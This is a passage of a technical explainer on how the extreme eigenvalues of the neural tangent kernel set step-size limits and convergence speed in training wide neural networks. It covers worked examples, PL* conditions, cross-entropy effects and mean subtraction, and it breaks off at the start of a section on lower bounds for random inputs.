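# How skip connections, random initialisation and overparameterisation control the extreme eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel, and why this governs trainability

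## What is the neural tangent kernel?

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs to a neural network. It measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the network's output on the other. Its values on all pairs of training examples form a square matrix, which largely determines how gradient descent proceeds in very wide networks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Theorists have since used it to work out which networks gradient descent can train, and how fast. Much of that work studies the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the matrix and how a network's design changes them.

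### From gradient descent to a matrix

A network with a single output is a function f(x; w). Here x is the input, a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and w is the list of all the network's adjustable parameters, often millions of them. Training starts from N examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, and looks for parameters that bring every f(xᵢ; w) close to its label. Most of the theory uses the squared loss:

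loss(w) = ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))²

Gradient descent computes the direction in parameter space in which this loss rises fastest and moves w a short distance in the opposite direction. The step size η, also called the learning rate, controls how far w moves.

To see what one step does to the predictions, collect the labels minus the predictions into a list of N numbers, the training error vector e. Then form the Jacobian J, a table with one row per example and one column per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which that example's output changes with that parameter. By the chain rule the gradient of the loss is −Jᵀe, so a step adds ηJᵀe to the parameters. For small steps, the predictions then change by J times that amount, which gives

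new e ≈ (I − ηK) e, with K = JJᵀ.

K is the NTK matrix, also called the Gram matrix. Its entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the parameter gradients at xᵢ and xⱼ. The entry is large when the two outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way, and zero when a step on one example does not change the output on the other. The approximation becomes exact as η shrinks to zero, a limit known as gradient flow.

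Tracking the network's predictions instead of its parameters makes training easier to analyse, because the loss is a non-convex and often non-smooth function of the parameters, while the equation for e is linear apart from any change in K. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) used this approach to prove convergence in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*.

### Eigenvectors as patterns of error

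An eigenvector of K is a nonzero vector v that K only rescales, so that Kv = λv for some number λ, called its eigenvalue. Since v has one entry per training example, it describes a pattern of errors over the training set. On a set of handwritten digits, one such pattern might be "too low on the sevens, too high on the ones". If the current errors are proportional to v, a gradient step multiplies all of them by 1 − ηλ.

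K is symmetric, so it has N mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and any training error vector is a sum of components along them. Under gradient flow, the component along an eigenvector v shrinks at each moment at a rate equal to v's eigenvalue λ (Benigni and Paquette, 2025, *Eigenvalue Distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Quadratic Scaling*). If K stays constant, this component decays as e^(−λt).

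No eigenvalue can be negative, because for a v of length one, λ equals the squared length of Jᵀv, the parameter gradient that this error pattern produces. If λ is zero, the pattern produces no gradient, and gradient descent leaves it unchanged. This always happens for some pattern when the network has fewer parameters than training examples, because J then has too few columns to span the N-dimensional space of errors. Overparameterisation, meaning more parameters than fitting the examples requires, removes this obstacle but does not by itself keep the smallest eigenvalue, λmin, well above zero. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue, λmax, to λmin. When κ is large, gradient descent corrects some patterns far more slowly than others.

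### The networks in question

A plain fully connected network passes the input through L layers. In the convention of Jacot and colleagues, each hidden layer computes

hˡ⁺¹ = σ( Wˡ hˡ / √m + β bˡ ),

where h⁰ = x, the matrix Wˡ holds the weights, bˡ holds the biases and β sets how much the biases count. The width m is the number of units, or neurons, in a layer; for the first layer the divisor is √d instead, since the input has d entries. The activation function σ acts on each entry separately. The most common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. The last layer has no activation.

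A residual network uses skip connections, which add each block's input to its output: hˡ⁺¹ = hˡ + α · block(hˡ). The branch scale α sets the weight of the block's output relative to the skip connection. Removing the skip connections leaves the plain network.

Gaussian initialisation draws each weight's starting value independently from a normal distribution, here with mean zero and variance one. J and K are then random too, because they depend on the weights.

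### The limit at large width

Jacot and colleagues proved that the NTK of a plain network at initialisation converges in probability to a fixed kernel as the hidden widths go to infinity. This limiting NTK depends on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial parameters, but not on the particular random draw. They also proved that the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays at its initial value over any fixed period of gradient flow on the squared loss. Each weight moves so little that the gradients hardly change, but there are enough weights that their small movements together fit the data.

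Both theorems carry conditions. The proofs send the widths to infinity one layer after another, which no real network does, and the second assumes an activation with a bounded second derivative, which leaves out ReLU. For ReLU networks at initialisation, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, dropped the one-after-another requirement and needed only that the narrowest hidden layer be wide enough. (How wide is a separate matter, and a contested one.)

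Jacot and colleagues also computed the kernel for finite ReLU networks of depth 4, using ten random initialisations at each of two widths, 500 and 10,000. They plotted the kernel between one fixed point on the unit circle and all the others. The average curve was almost the same at both widths, but the curves varied less between initialisations at width 10,000. After 200 steps of gradient descent, the kernel had visibly grown at width 500 but had barely changed at width 10,000.

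Terminology varies. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) call the kernel of a finite network the empirical kernel, which is a useful name. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) uses "NTK" only for this random kernel and "frozen NTK" for its infinite-width limit.

### The recursion, and where the feature kernel enters

The limiting kernel has a formula that builds it one layer at a time. It needs two simpler kernels. The first is the feature kernel F, which records how similar two inputs look to a random network. Other papers call it the conjugate, Gaussian process or NNGP kernel. The second, D, does the same for the slopes of the activation function. For two inputs x and x′:

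F⁽¹⁾ = x·x′/d + β²

F⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = E[σ(u)σ(v)] + β²

D⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = E[σ′(u)σ′(v)]

Here u and v are a pair of Gaussian variables with mean zero, whose variances and covariance are the values of F⁽ˡ⁾ on x and x′. The limiting NTK, written Θ, starts from Θ⁽¹⁾ = F⁽¹⁾ and then follows

Θ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = F⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ + D⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ · Θ⁽ˡ⁾.

*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) derives the two terms by splitting the parameters into those of the last layer and those of all earlier layers. The derivative of the output with respect to a last-layer weight is the feature that the weight multiplies, divided by √m. The inner product of these derivatives at x and x′ is an average over m features, which converges to its expected value by the law of large numbers. Adding the bias term gives F⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾. For an earlier parameter, the chain rule brings in the last-layer weights, the slopes σ′ and the derivatives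 of the layer below. The inner products of those lower derivatives are already known to converge to Θ⁽ˡ⁾, which leaves an average of squared weights times slopes that converges to D⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾.

The feature kernel is the last layer's contribution to the NTK, and the product D · Θ is the contribution of all the layers below it. If we freeze every layer except the last, the NTK reduces to the feature kernel, as Lee and colleagues point out. Unrolling the recursion gives one term per layer, equal to that layer's feature kernel multiplied by the slope kernels of all the layers above it.

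### Two examples, worked by hand

A small case shows what the eigenvalues respond to. Take the two-layer ReLU network that Du and colleagues analysed,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x),

in which each output weight aᵣ is +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed, so that gradient descent trains only the first-layer weights wᵣ. Let the training set be two inputs of length one with an angle θ between them.

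The gradient of f with respect to wᵣ is aᵣx/√m if the neuron is active on x, and zero if it is not. A neuron therefore contributes to the kernel between the two inputs only if it is active on both, and then it contributes their inner product, cos θ, divided by m. A random Gaussian wᵣ is active on both with probability (π − θ)/(2π). In the wide limit the kernel entry is the product of the two factors, a closed form that Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, also use:

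K₁₂ = cos θ (π − θ)/(2π)

Setting θ to zero gives the diagonal entries, K₁₁ = K₂₂ = ½. The matrix therefore has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues ½ + K₁₂ and ½ − K₁₂. The first eigenvector represents equal errors on the two examples, and the second represents errors of equal size and opposite sign.

| Angle between inputs | K₁₂ | λmax | λmin | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
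| 60° | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 2 |
| 30° | 0.361 | 0.861 | 0.139 | 6.2 |
| 10° | 0.465 | 0.965 | 0.035 | 28 |
| 1° | 0.497 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 349 |

At 60 degrees the eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3, and the network corrects the slower pattern at half the speed of the faster one. At 10 degrees the inputs are nearly identical. About 47% of the neurons are active on both inputs, 2.8% on only the first, and 2.8% on only the second. The two gradients are therefore almost the same, and nearly any step that raises one output raises the other. This helps if both examples have the label 1. If one has the label 1 and the other −1, the network has to use the small difference between the gradients to move the outputs in opposite directions, and it takes about 28 times as long to shrink the error by the same proportion as when the labels match.

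Du and colleagues proved that λmin in this setting is positive for any number of examples, provided no two inputs are parallel. As the table shows, it can still be very small, because a single close pair of inputs is enough to push it towards zero.

The ReLU helps with such pairs. For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the kernel entry is cos θ, and κ is about 131 at 10 degrees. The ReLU network can also tell the two inputs apart through neurons that are active on only one of them, which the linear model lacks.

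If we also train the output weights, the NTK becomes the sum of the feature kernel and the first-layer part just computed, as Benigni and Paquette write it for two-layer networks. At 10 degrees, the feature kernel alone has eigenvalues of about 0.993 and 0.007, so κ is about 136. The sum has eigenvalues of about 1.958 and 0.042, so its κ is 46. Training the second layer raises λmin from 0.035 to 0.042, but it also doubles λmax, so the conditioning gets worse.

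### Scaling conventions

Papers put the constants in different places, so their eigenvalues have to be converted before they can be compared. Some of the differences multiply the whole matrix by one number. Many authors double the ReLU kernel at each layer so that signals keep their size with depth; in the example above this turns 2/3 and 1/3 into 4/3 and 2/3. Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2021), in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, define the empirical matrix without dividing by √m, and let the inputs have length of order √d. With weights of variance one and all hidden layers wide enough, their λmin grows in proportion to d times the product of the hidden widths. For a three-layer network with hidden widths of 1,000, the raw matrix is about 250,000 times the normalised one, but both have the same condition number.

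Other conventions change κ as well. In the standard parameterisation, the layer has no factor 1/√m, and the weights start with variance of order 1/m. The network computes the same random function at initialisation, but its derivatives differ. Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues (2020) note in *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization* that the kernel's entries then diverge as the width grows, and that the largest stable step size falls like 1/m.

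The growth is also uneven across layers. In the two-layer example, the output weights' contribution to the kernel grows in proportion to m while the first layer's stays fixed, so the feature kernel dominates at large width. At 10 degrees, κ moves from 46 towards 136 with the same architecture and data. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) relies on this effect to approximate training a wide two-layer network by training only its output weights. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) likewise finds that using a single learning rate for all parameters makes the first layer and the biases redundant in the kernel. Lee and colleagues report that the two conventions agree again when each group of parameters has its own width-dependent learning rate.

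Weight variance can also appear as an explicit setting, written σw² in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2020). It multiplies the D · Θ term at every layer, so its effect compounds with depth.

Finally, some papers average the loss over the N examples instead of summing it, which divides every eigenvalue by N. Jacot and colleagues use the average. For a network of width 10,000 and 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, they found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, which would be about 23.4, 0.55 and 0.40 with a summed loss. Under either convention, the first is about 42 times the second. Its eigenvector is almost constant across the images, so it corresponds to being wrong by almost the same amount on every digit. The gap between the first two eigenvalues was about ten times bigger when they set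 the bias scale β to 1.0 instead of their usual 0.1, which they remark makes training harder.

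## Why do its extreme eigenvalues set the speed of training?

Gradient descent uses one step size η for every error pattern. The largest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix limits how big η can be, and the smallest then determines how long the slowest pattern takes to shrink.

### From eigenvalues to a number of steps

Let e(t) be the training error vector after t steps. If K stays fixed, the update from the previous section becomes a recursion:

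e(t+1) = (I − ηK) e(t)

The component cᵢ of the error along each unit eigenvector of K then follows

cᵢ(t) = (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ cᵢ(0),

and the loss is half the sum of the squared components.

A component with a positive eigenvalue shrinks only if 1 − ηλᵢ lies between −1 and 1, which means η < 2/λᵢ. The largest eigenvalue gives the tightest limit, so training is stable only if η < 2/λmax. When η is between 1/λmax and 2/λmax, the top component changes sign at every step but still shrinks. Above 2/λmax it grows, even while the other components are shrinking. In the two-example ReLU network with inputs 10 degrees apart, λmax is 0.965 and the limit on η is 2.07. At η = 2.1, any error that the two examples share grows by 2.7% per step, or about fourteenfold in 100 steps.

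Now take the safe choice η = 1/λmax. The slowest component shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλmin = 1 − 1/κ per step. To reduce it to a fraction ε of its starting size takes

t = log(1/ε) / (−log(1 − 1/κ)) ≤ κ log(1/ε)

steps, and for large κ the two sides are nearly equal. These are the counts for a hundredfold reduction in the two-example network:

| Angle between inputs | κ | Steps at η = 1/λmax | Steps at the best fixed η |
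|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 30° | 6.2 | 27 | 15 |
| 10° | 28 | 125 | 64 |
| 1° | 349 | 1,607 | 805 |

The last column uses η = 2/(λmax + λmin), which *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (Zhao, Singh and Lucchi, 2024) gives as the best constant step size for a quadratic loss. With this step size, the fastest and slowest components both shrink by a factor of (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step. This roughly halves the number of steps when κ is large, but the number still grows in proportion to κ. This step size also leaves little margin. At 10 degrees it is 2.0, just under the limit of 2.07.

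The number of steps depends on κ rather than on λmin alone, because multiplying K by a constant can be offset by dividing η by the same constant. For example, the unnormalised matrix of Nguyen and colleagues needs a much smaller step size but the same number of steps. Xiao and colleagues therefore use κ to measure trainability, and expect a network to become untrainable if κ diverges with depth. Their experiments also supported 2/λmax as the scale of the largest usable step size, although they note that no rigorous limit exists for networks of finite width.

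The bound κ log(1/ε) holds even for the worst possible labels. Training is faster when the errors lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, as they often do on real data.

### How closely a network follows the recursion

The recursion is exact for a model that is linear in its parameters, because J is constant. In a neural network, each step changes J, which adds terms of order η² and higher to the change in the outputs.

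These terms fade as the width grows. *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (2019) proves that, for deep networks without activation functions, each gradient step changes the output in exact proportion to η in the large-width limit. The NTK therefore governs finite steps as well as gradient flow. Extending the proof to smooth activations relies on an assumption about exchanging two limits. Lee and colleagues proved that, below a threshold learning rate, a wide network stays within a distance of order 1/√m of its linear approximation throughout training. They also trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the kernel fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, faster than the theoretical bound of 1/√m.

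*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that, for a network of ordinary width, the relevant matrix is the empirical kernel matrix at the current parameters. If that matrix changes, each step has its own λmin, and the guaranteed overall reduction is the product of a different factor for each step. Zhao and colleagues use this kind of argument, for strongly convex losses, to explain why the condition number at initialisation still matters. Bad initial conditioning slows the early steps, and its effect fades if the conditioning improves. The largest eigenvalue can also rise during training until it reaches the stability limit, a phenomenon known as the edge of stability.

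### A gradient that shrinks no faster than the loss allows

A second argument reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that K is fixed. The gradient of the squared loss is −Jᵀe, so its squared length is eᵀJJᵀe = eᵀKe. For any symmetric matrix, this quantity lies between λmin‖e‖² and λmax‖e‖². Since the loss is ½‖e‖²,

2λmin · Loss ≤ ‖gradient‖² ≤ 2λmax · Loss.

Both halves hold at every setting of the parameters and at any width, provided that the eigenvalues are those of K at that setting.

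If λmin stays above some μ > 0 throughout a region, the left half is a Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, which means that the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the loss. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) traces this condition to Polyak's work of 1963. At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so the loss must be zero too. The region therefore contains no poor local minima and no saddle points where gradient descent could stall. It also has no plateaus at high loss, because the gradient can be small only where the loss is small.

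Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to ‖gradient‖², so the inequality also implies that the loss decays at least as fast as e^(−2μt). For finite steps we also need an upper bound B on the curvature of the loss. A step of size η then lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ηB/2)‖gradient‖². If η ≤ 1/B, this is at least ½η‖gradient‖², and therefore at least ημ · Loss, so each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ημ. In the fixed-kernel calculation this factor was (1 − ηλmin)², so the general argument overestimates the number of steps by a factor of about two.

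None of this requires the loss to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For example, the network f(x) = abx, with parameters a and b and a single training example x = 1, y = 1, has the non-convex loss ½(1 − ab)². The loss is zero at (2, ½) and (½, 2), but 0.158 halfway between them, at (1.25, 1.25), where a convex loss would also be zero. Gradient descent still works because K, which here is the single number a² + b², is at least 2 everywhere on the curve of zero loss, ab = 1, and stays well above zero nearby. The only stationary point that does not fit the example is a = b = 0, where the loss is ½, and this is also the only point where K = 0.

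### Liu, Zhu and Belkin's local condition

The original Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition compares the gradient with the gap between the current loss and its global minimum. That minimum is usually unknown in advance, so the condition is hard to check at a given point, as *Fit without fear* (2021) points out. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, use a version they call PL*. It replaces the unknown minimum by zero, the loss of a perfect fit, and has to hold only within a chosen set of parameters. For the squared loss, it holds with constant μ wherever λmin(K) ≥ μ. (Their opening definition leaves out the factor 2 that appears in their proof, which matters when comparing constants.)

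They argue that convexity is unsuitable for analysing overparameterised models, even close to a solution. With p parameters and N < p examples, the perfect fits generally form a surface of dimension p − N. The minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, so the loss cannot be convex if this surface is curved. In the two-parameter network, for example, the loss curves downwards in one direction just beyond the curve of perfect fits, where ab is slightly above 1.

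By contrast, PL* should hold almost everywhere when p ≥ N. It fails where J loses rank. By counting the conditions for this, Liu and colleagues find that such points generally form a set with p − N + 1 fewer dimensions than the parameter space. In the two-parameter example, the set has two fewer dimensions, so it is the single point a = b = 0. The count is a heuristic, and even when the set is small, λmin can be tiny across a wide region around it. If p < N, λmin is zero everywhere and PL* cannot hold for all labels.

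Extra parameters can also lower κ. For a matrix J with independent Gaussian entries, Liu and colleagues quote an upper bound on the expected value of log κ. With 1,000 examples, the bound falls from 17.4 at 1,001 parameters to 6.4 at 2,000. The entries of a real network's Jacobian are far from independent, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

Their main convergence theorem needs PL* only in a ball around the starting point. Let G be an upper bound on the largest singular value of J in that ball, so that G² bounds λmax, and let S bound how fast J changes as the parameters move. If PL* holds with constant μ within a radius of 2G‖e(0)‖/μ, then

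- the ball contains a perfect fit, and
- gradient descent with η ≤ 1/(G² + S‖e(0)‖) reaches one, multiplying the loss by at most 1 − ημ at each step.

The largest eigenvalue again sets the step-size limit, with a correction for the change in J. If J is constant, S is zero and the guaranteed number of steps is again proportional to κ.

The linear case shows why the radius depends on the eigenvalues. To remove one unit of error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the parameters of a linear model have to move a distance of 1/√λ. At 10 degrees in the two-example network, that distance is 1.0 for errors of the same sign and 5.3 for errors of opposite sign. Error patterns with small eigenvalues therefore take more steps to remove and also move the parameters further from initialisation, where K can have changed more. With G² = λmax and μ = λmin, the theorem's radius is 2√κ times the greatest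 distance that a linear model could need, or about ten times at 10 degrees.

We still have to show that PL* holds throughout such a ball. Liu and colleagues start from a positive λmin at initialisation and bound how much K can change. The second derivatives of a wide network's output shrink roughly as 1/√m, so with enough width λmin cannot fall far inside the ball. The proof assumes twice-differentiable activations, which excludes ReLU, though they expect the result to hold for ReLU too. *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* extends the bound on the second derivatives to almost any feedforward architecture, including those with skip connections, but for these architectures it proves a positive initial λmin only for a single training example.

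A nearly constant kernel is sufficient for this argument but not necessary. Liu and colleagues show that PL* still holds when a non-linear function with slope bounded away from zero follows the last layer, even though the kernel can then change substantially at any width. Other work now starts from this local condition. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025), for example, applies it to gradient descent with added random noise over a finite time.

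The theory also covers two more realistic settings, with weaker guarantees. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step, still converges exponentially in expectation under PL*. But the permitted step size is much smaller, and with batches of one example the bound on the number of passes through the data is proportional to κ² instead of κ. Here κ is defined using a worst-case bound on curvature. When a model has slightly too few parameters for a perfect fit, Liu and colleagues require the PL* inequality only where the loss is above a threshold ε. Gradient descent then reaches a loss of ε at the same exponential rate, but is not guaranteed to go lower.

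### The same eigenvalues as curvature

The eigenvalues of K = JJᵀ describe both the errors on the training set and, through the Gauss-Newton matrix JᵀJ, the shape of the loss in parameter space. K has one row and one column per example, while JᵀJ has one of each per parameter.

The two share their non-zero eigenvalues. If JJᵀv = λv, then multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives

JᵀJ(Jᵀv) = λ(Jᵀv).

So Jᵀv is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with the same eigenvalue, and it is nonzero because its squared length is λ. Each error pattern therefore has a matching direction in parameter space, along which gradient descent moves to correct it. The larger the pattern's eigenvalue, the more sharply the loss curves along that direction. When K is invertible, κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest of these curvatures, and 2/λmax is the usual stability limit on the step size for gradient descent on a quadratic.

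The full matrix of second derivatives of the loss, known as the Hessian, has another term:

Hessian = JᵀJ − Σᵢ eᵢ · (second derivatives of f at xᵢ).

The extra term is zero when the errors are zero, so the two matrices are equal at a perfect fit. They are also nearly equal throughout training in a very wide network, where the second derivatives of f are small. In other cases the extra term can be substantial and can make some curvatures negative.

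JᵀJ has at most N non-zero eigenvalues, however many parameters there are. If the two-example network has two inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, and we train only the first layer, JᵀJ is a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix with at least 1,998 zero eigenvalues. Each zero eigenvalue corresponds to a direction in which the parameters can move without changing either training prediction, to first order. At a perfect fit, the Hessian has the same zero eigenvalues. The two-parameter example has one such direction, tangent to the curve ab = 1.

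The ratio of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue to its smallest is therefore infinite for every overparameterised network at a perfect fit, including those that train easily. The flat directions do not slow training, because the gradient −Jᵀe has no component along the zero directions of JᵀJ. Zhao and colleagues instead divide the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix by its smallest non-zero eigenvalue, and call the result the pseudo-condition number. For a single-output network, it equals κ whenever K is invertible. If K is singular, κ is infinite because some error pattern never shrinks, but the pseudo-condition number excludes that pattern.

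Zhao and colleagues tested the link by removing different proportions of the weights from a 20-layer residual network before training it on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Networks with more weights removed had larger condition numbers and trained more slowly. This fits the theory, but removing weights also changes which functions a network can represent, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of conditioning.

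### What changes under cross-entropy

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss instead of the squared loss. With two classes, the network turns its output f into a probability o = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) that the label y is 1, and the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. Its derivative with respect to f is o − y, so under gradient flow the outputs on the training set change at the rate K(y − o).

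Under the logistic loss, K stays in the equation, but labels minus probabilities replace the training error vector, and the equation is no longer linear in the outputs. The curvature changes from JᵀJ to JᵀDJ, where D is a diagonal matrix with the entry o(1 − o) for each example, and o is the predicted probability. These entries are at most ¼, and they go to zero as the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. For a fixed kernel, the curvature never exceeds λmax/4, so the step size can safely be larger than under the squared loss.

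However, training with cross-entropy slows as it approaches a perfect fit. There the loss for a label of 1 is about 1 − o, so the squared gradient is proportional to the square of the loss. As the loss approaches zero, the squared gradient falls below any fixed multiple of it, and the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality fails in the limit. For one example with label 1, an output that starts at zero and a fixed K, each hundredfold reduction in the squared loss takes a time of 2.3/K. Under cross-entropy, the first hundredfold reduction takes about 148/K and the next about 14,300/K.

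Cross-entropy also has no minimum at any finite output when the labels are certain, because a more confident correct prediction always has a lower loss. In *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) showed how this affects the kernel of fully connected ReLU networks and residual networks with fully connected blocks. They proved that if gradient flow continues indefinitely, the empirical kernel of any finite-width network will at some time differ from the limiting kernel by at least λmin/(2N²) for some pair of inputs, where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting NTK matrix.

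The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the empirical kernel stayed close to its limit at all times. Its smallest eigenvalue would then stay above a positive constant, which would drive the outputs on the training examples to infinity. Outputs that large require parameters far from initialisation, and in these networks such parameters make the kernel unbounded, so it could not have stayed close to a fixed limit. In the two-parameter network, for example, K = a² + b² is never less than 2|ab|, so if the output grows without limit, the kernel does too.

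In their main experiment on real data, Yu and colleagues trained a four-layer network of width 500 to separate odd from even MNIST digits. They followed the kernel at three points for 100,000 passes through the data, and its values kept drifting away from their initial values. The theorem is weaker than what the experiment shows. With 1,000 examples, the guaranteed gap is one two-millionth of λmin, and Yu and colleagues leave open whether the kernel must go to infinity and how fast. The result is also compatible with a nearly constant kernel over a fixed training time, since a wide enough network can stay close to the limit for that long.

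Two common changes to training remove the cause of the divergence. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues proved in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) that a wide network with smooth activations stays close to its linear approximation throughout training if the loss includes a penalty on the squared distance from the initial parameters. The same holds without the penalty under label smoothing, which replaces labels of 0 and 1 with probabilities strictly between them. With one output per class, the result without the penalty applies after subtracting the average output. Under label smoothing, the outputs that minimise the loss are finite, and the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality holds again with the constant λmin · μ_C, where μ_C depends on the loss and the labels.

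That second constant can be extremely small. If the total initial loss is at most 1 and the smallest label probability is 0.05, the proof of Plenk and colleagues gives a μ_C of about one billionth, and a smaller μ_C requires a wider network. When they repeated the odd-even MNIST experiment, the kernel stabilised under label smoothing but still moved noticeably from its starting value. With a penalty of strength 0.01 it hardly moved, even in a fairly narrow network. The penalty also makes the guaranteed speed independent of λmin. In their proof the gradient decays at a rate of half the penalty strength, but training ends at a compromise between fitting the labels and staying near the initial parameters.

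## What sets the extreme eigenvalues of a very wide network?

In the infinite-width limit, the NTK matrix does not depend on the random draw of the weights, so only the training inputs and the network's design determine its eigenvalues.

The extreme eigenvalues also depend on the size of the training set. A new example adds a row and a column to K and leaves the other entries unchanged. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem for symmetric matrices, λmax then cannot fall and λmin cannot rise, so κ never improves as the training set grows. How fast it gets worse depends on how the inputs lie relative to each other.

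### One large eigenvalue

Suppose first that all inputs have the same length and every pair is at the same angle. Then K has one number, a, on the diagonal and another, b, everywhere else, with 0 ≤ b < a. Each row sums to a + (N − 1)b, so the constant error pattern (1, 1, …, 1) is an eigenvector with that eigenvalue. If the entries of a pattern sum to zero, the b terms cancel and K simply multiplies the pattern by a − b. There are N − 1 independent patterns of this kind. Therefore

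λmax = a + (N − 1)b,  λmin = a − b,  κ = 1 + Nb/(a − b).

For example, suppose the inputs are mutually perpendicular and of length one, and both layers of the two-layer ReLU network are trained, so that a = 1. The first layer contributes nothing to b, because its kernel contains the factor cos θ, which is zero for perpendicular inputs. The feature kernel contributes 1/(2π), or 0.159, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so have a positive inner product even when the inputs are perpendicular. With 1,000 examples, one eigenvalue is 160, the other 999 are 0.84, and κ is 190. With 10,000 examples, λmin is still 0.84, but λmax is 1,592 and κ is 1,894.

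Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) showed in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* that deep networks with random inputs have nearly the same matrix. Their inputs had independent Gaussian entries, so in high dimension the inputs have almost equal lengths and are almost perpendicular to each other. Here b is positive if the network has biases, or if the activation has a non-zero average over a Gaussian input, as ReLU and the sigmoid do. For tanh without biases, b is zero and the large eigenvalue may disappear.

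They described the result as one huge eigenvalue that grows in proportion to the width and many tiny ones whose average falls like 1/m. Both scalings depend on conventions. Their matrix is the Fisher information matrix, which for the squared loss is the Gauss-Newton matrix divided by N, so most of the tiny eigenvalues are the harmless exact zeros of an overparameterised network. They also used the standard parameterisation, in which a and b grow with width. Their paper *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) converts the result to the scaling used for the NTK, which removes the dependence on width. The average eigenvalue of K then does not depend on N, while λmax grows in proportion to N.

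This accounts for the dominant first eigenvalue that Jacot and colleagues measured on MNIST, and suggests why a larger bias scale widened the gap between it and the second. Biases add a similar positive amount to every entry of K. If that amount is exactly c, λmax rises by Nc while a − b does not change.

Karakida and colleagues used their formula to predict the largest workable step size, 2/λmax, from the weight and bias variances alone. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, multiplies this limit by one plus that fraction. They tested the prediction on four-layer tanh, ReLU and linear networks. In the first test, they trained each network for 100 steps on 100 Gaussian inputs with labels from a random network of the same kind. Every run above the predicted limit diverged. Some runs below it also diverged, but the region where this happened shrank as the networks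 got wider.

The prediction also matched the boundary on MNIST, with random batches of 500 images and a single pass through the data. This result goes beyond the theorem, which concerns a perfect fit whose parameters look like a fresh random draw.

The largest eigenvalue corresponds to a constant error, meaning the same error on every training example. We can remove it by subtracting the average output over the training set from each output, so that a constant error produces no gradient. In the idealised matrix, this lowers the largest eigenvalue from a + (N − 1)b to a − b, and the remaining N − 1 error patterns all shrink at the same speed.

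Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks*, worked out how far this holds in a random deep network, again using the standard parameterisation and the averaged loss. If N stays fixed while the width m grows, subtraction lowers λmax by a constant factor, but λmax still grows in proportion to m. If N grows in proportion to m, subtraction reduces λmax from order m to between a constant and order √m. In their experiments with N = m, λmax stayed roughly constant.

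Mean subtraction is one part of batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's values across the examples and then adds a new bias term that sets the average output. Karakida and colleagues found that batch normalisation lowers λmax in the last layer but, in many settings, not in the middle layers. Layer normalisation, which standardises across the units for one example at a time, does not lower it. A lower λmax allows a larger step size, but none of these methods raises λmin.

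A network with C outputs has C of these large eigenvalues. They are equal in the limit under the squared loss but spread out under cross-entropy. Karakida and colleagues also trained a three-layer network of width 2,000 with cross-entropy. The largest eigenvalue of the kernel stayed constant, while the largest curvature of the loss fell towards zero as the predictions became more confident.

### A lower bound for random inputs

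Nguyen and colleagues proved that for deep ReLU networks with random inputs, λmin stays away from zero, provided the input dimension is large enough. This needed proof because random inputs are only approximately perpendicular, and with many examples the small inner products could add up and pull λmin towards zero.

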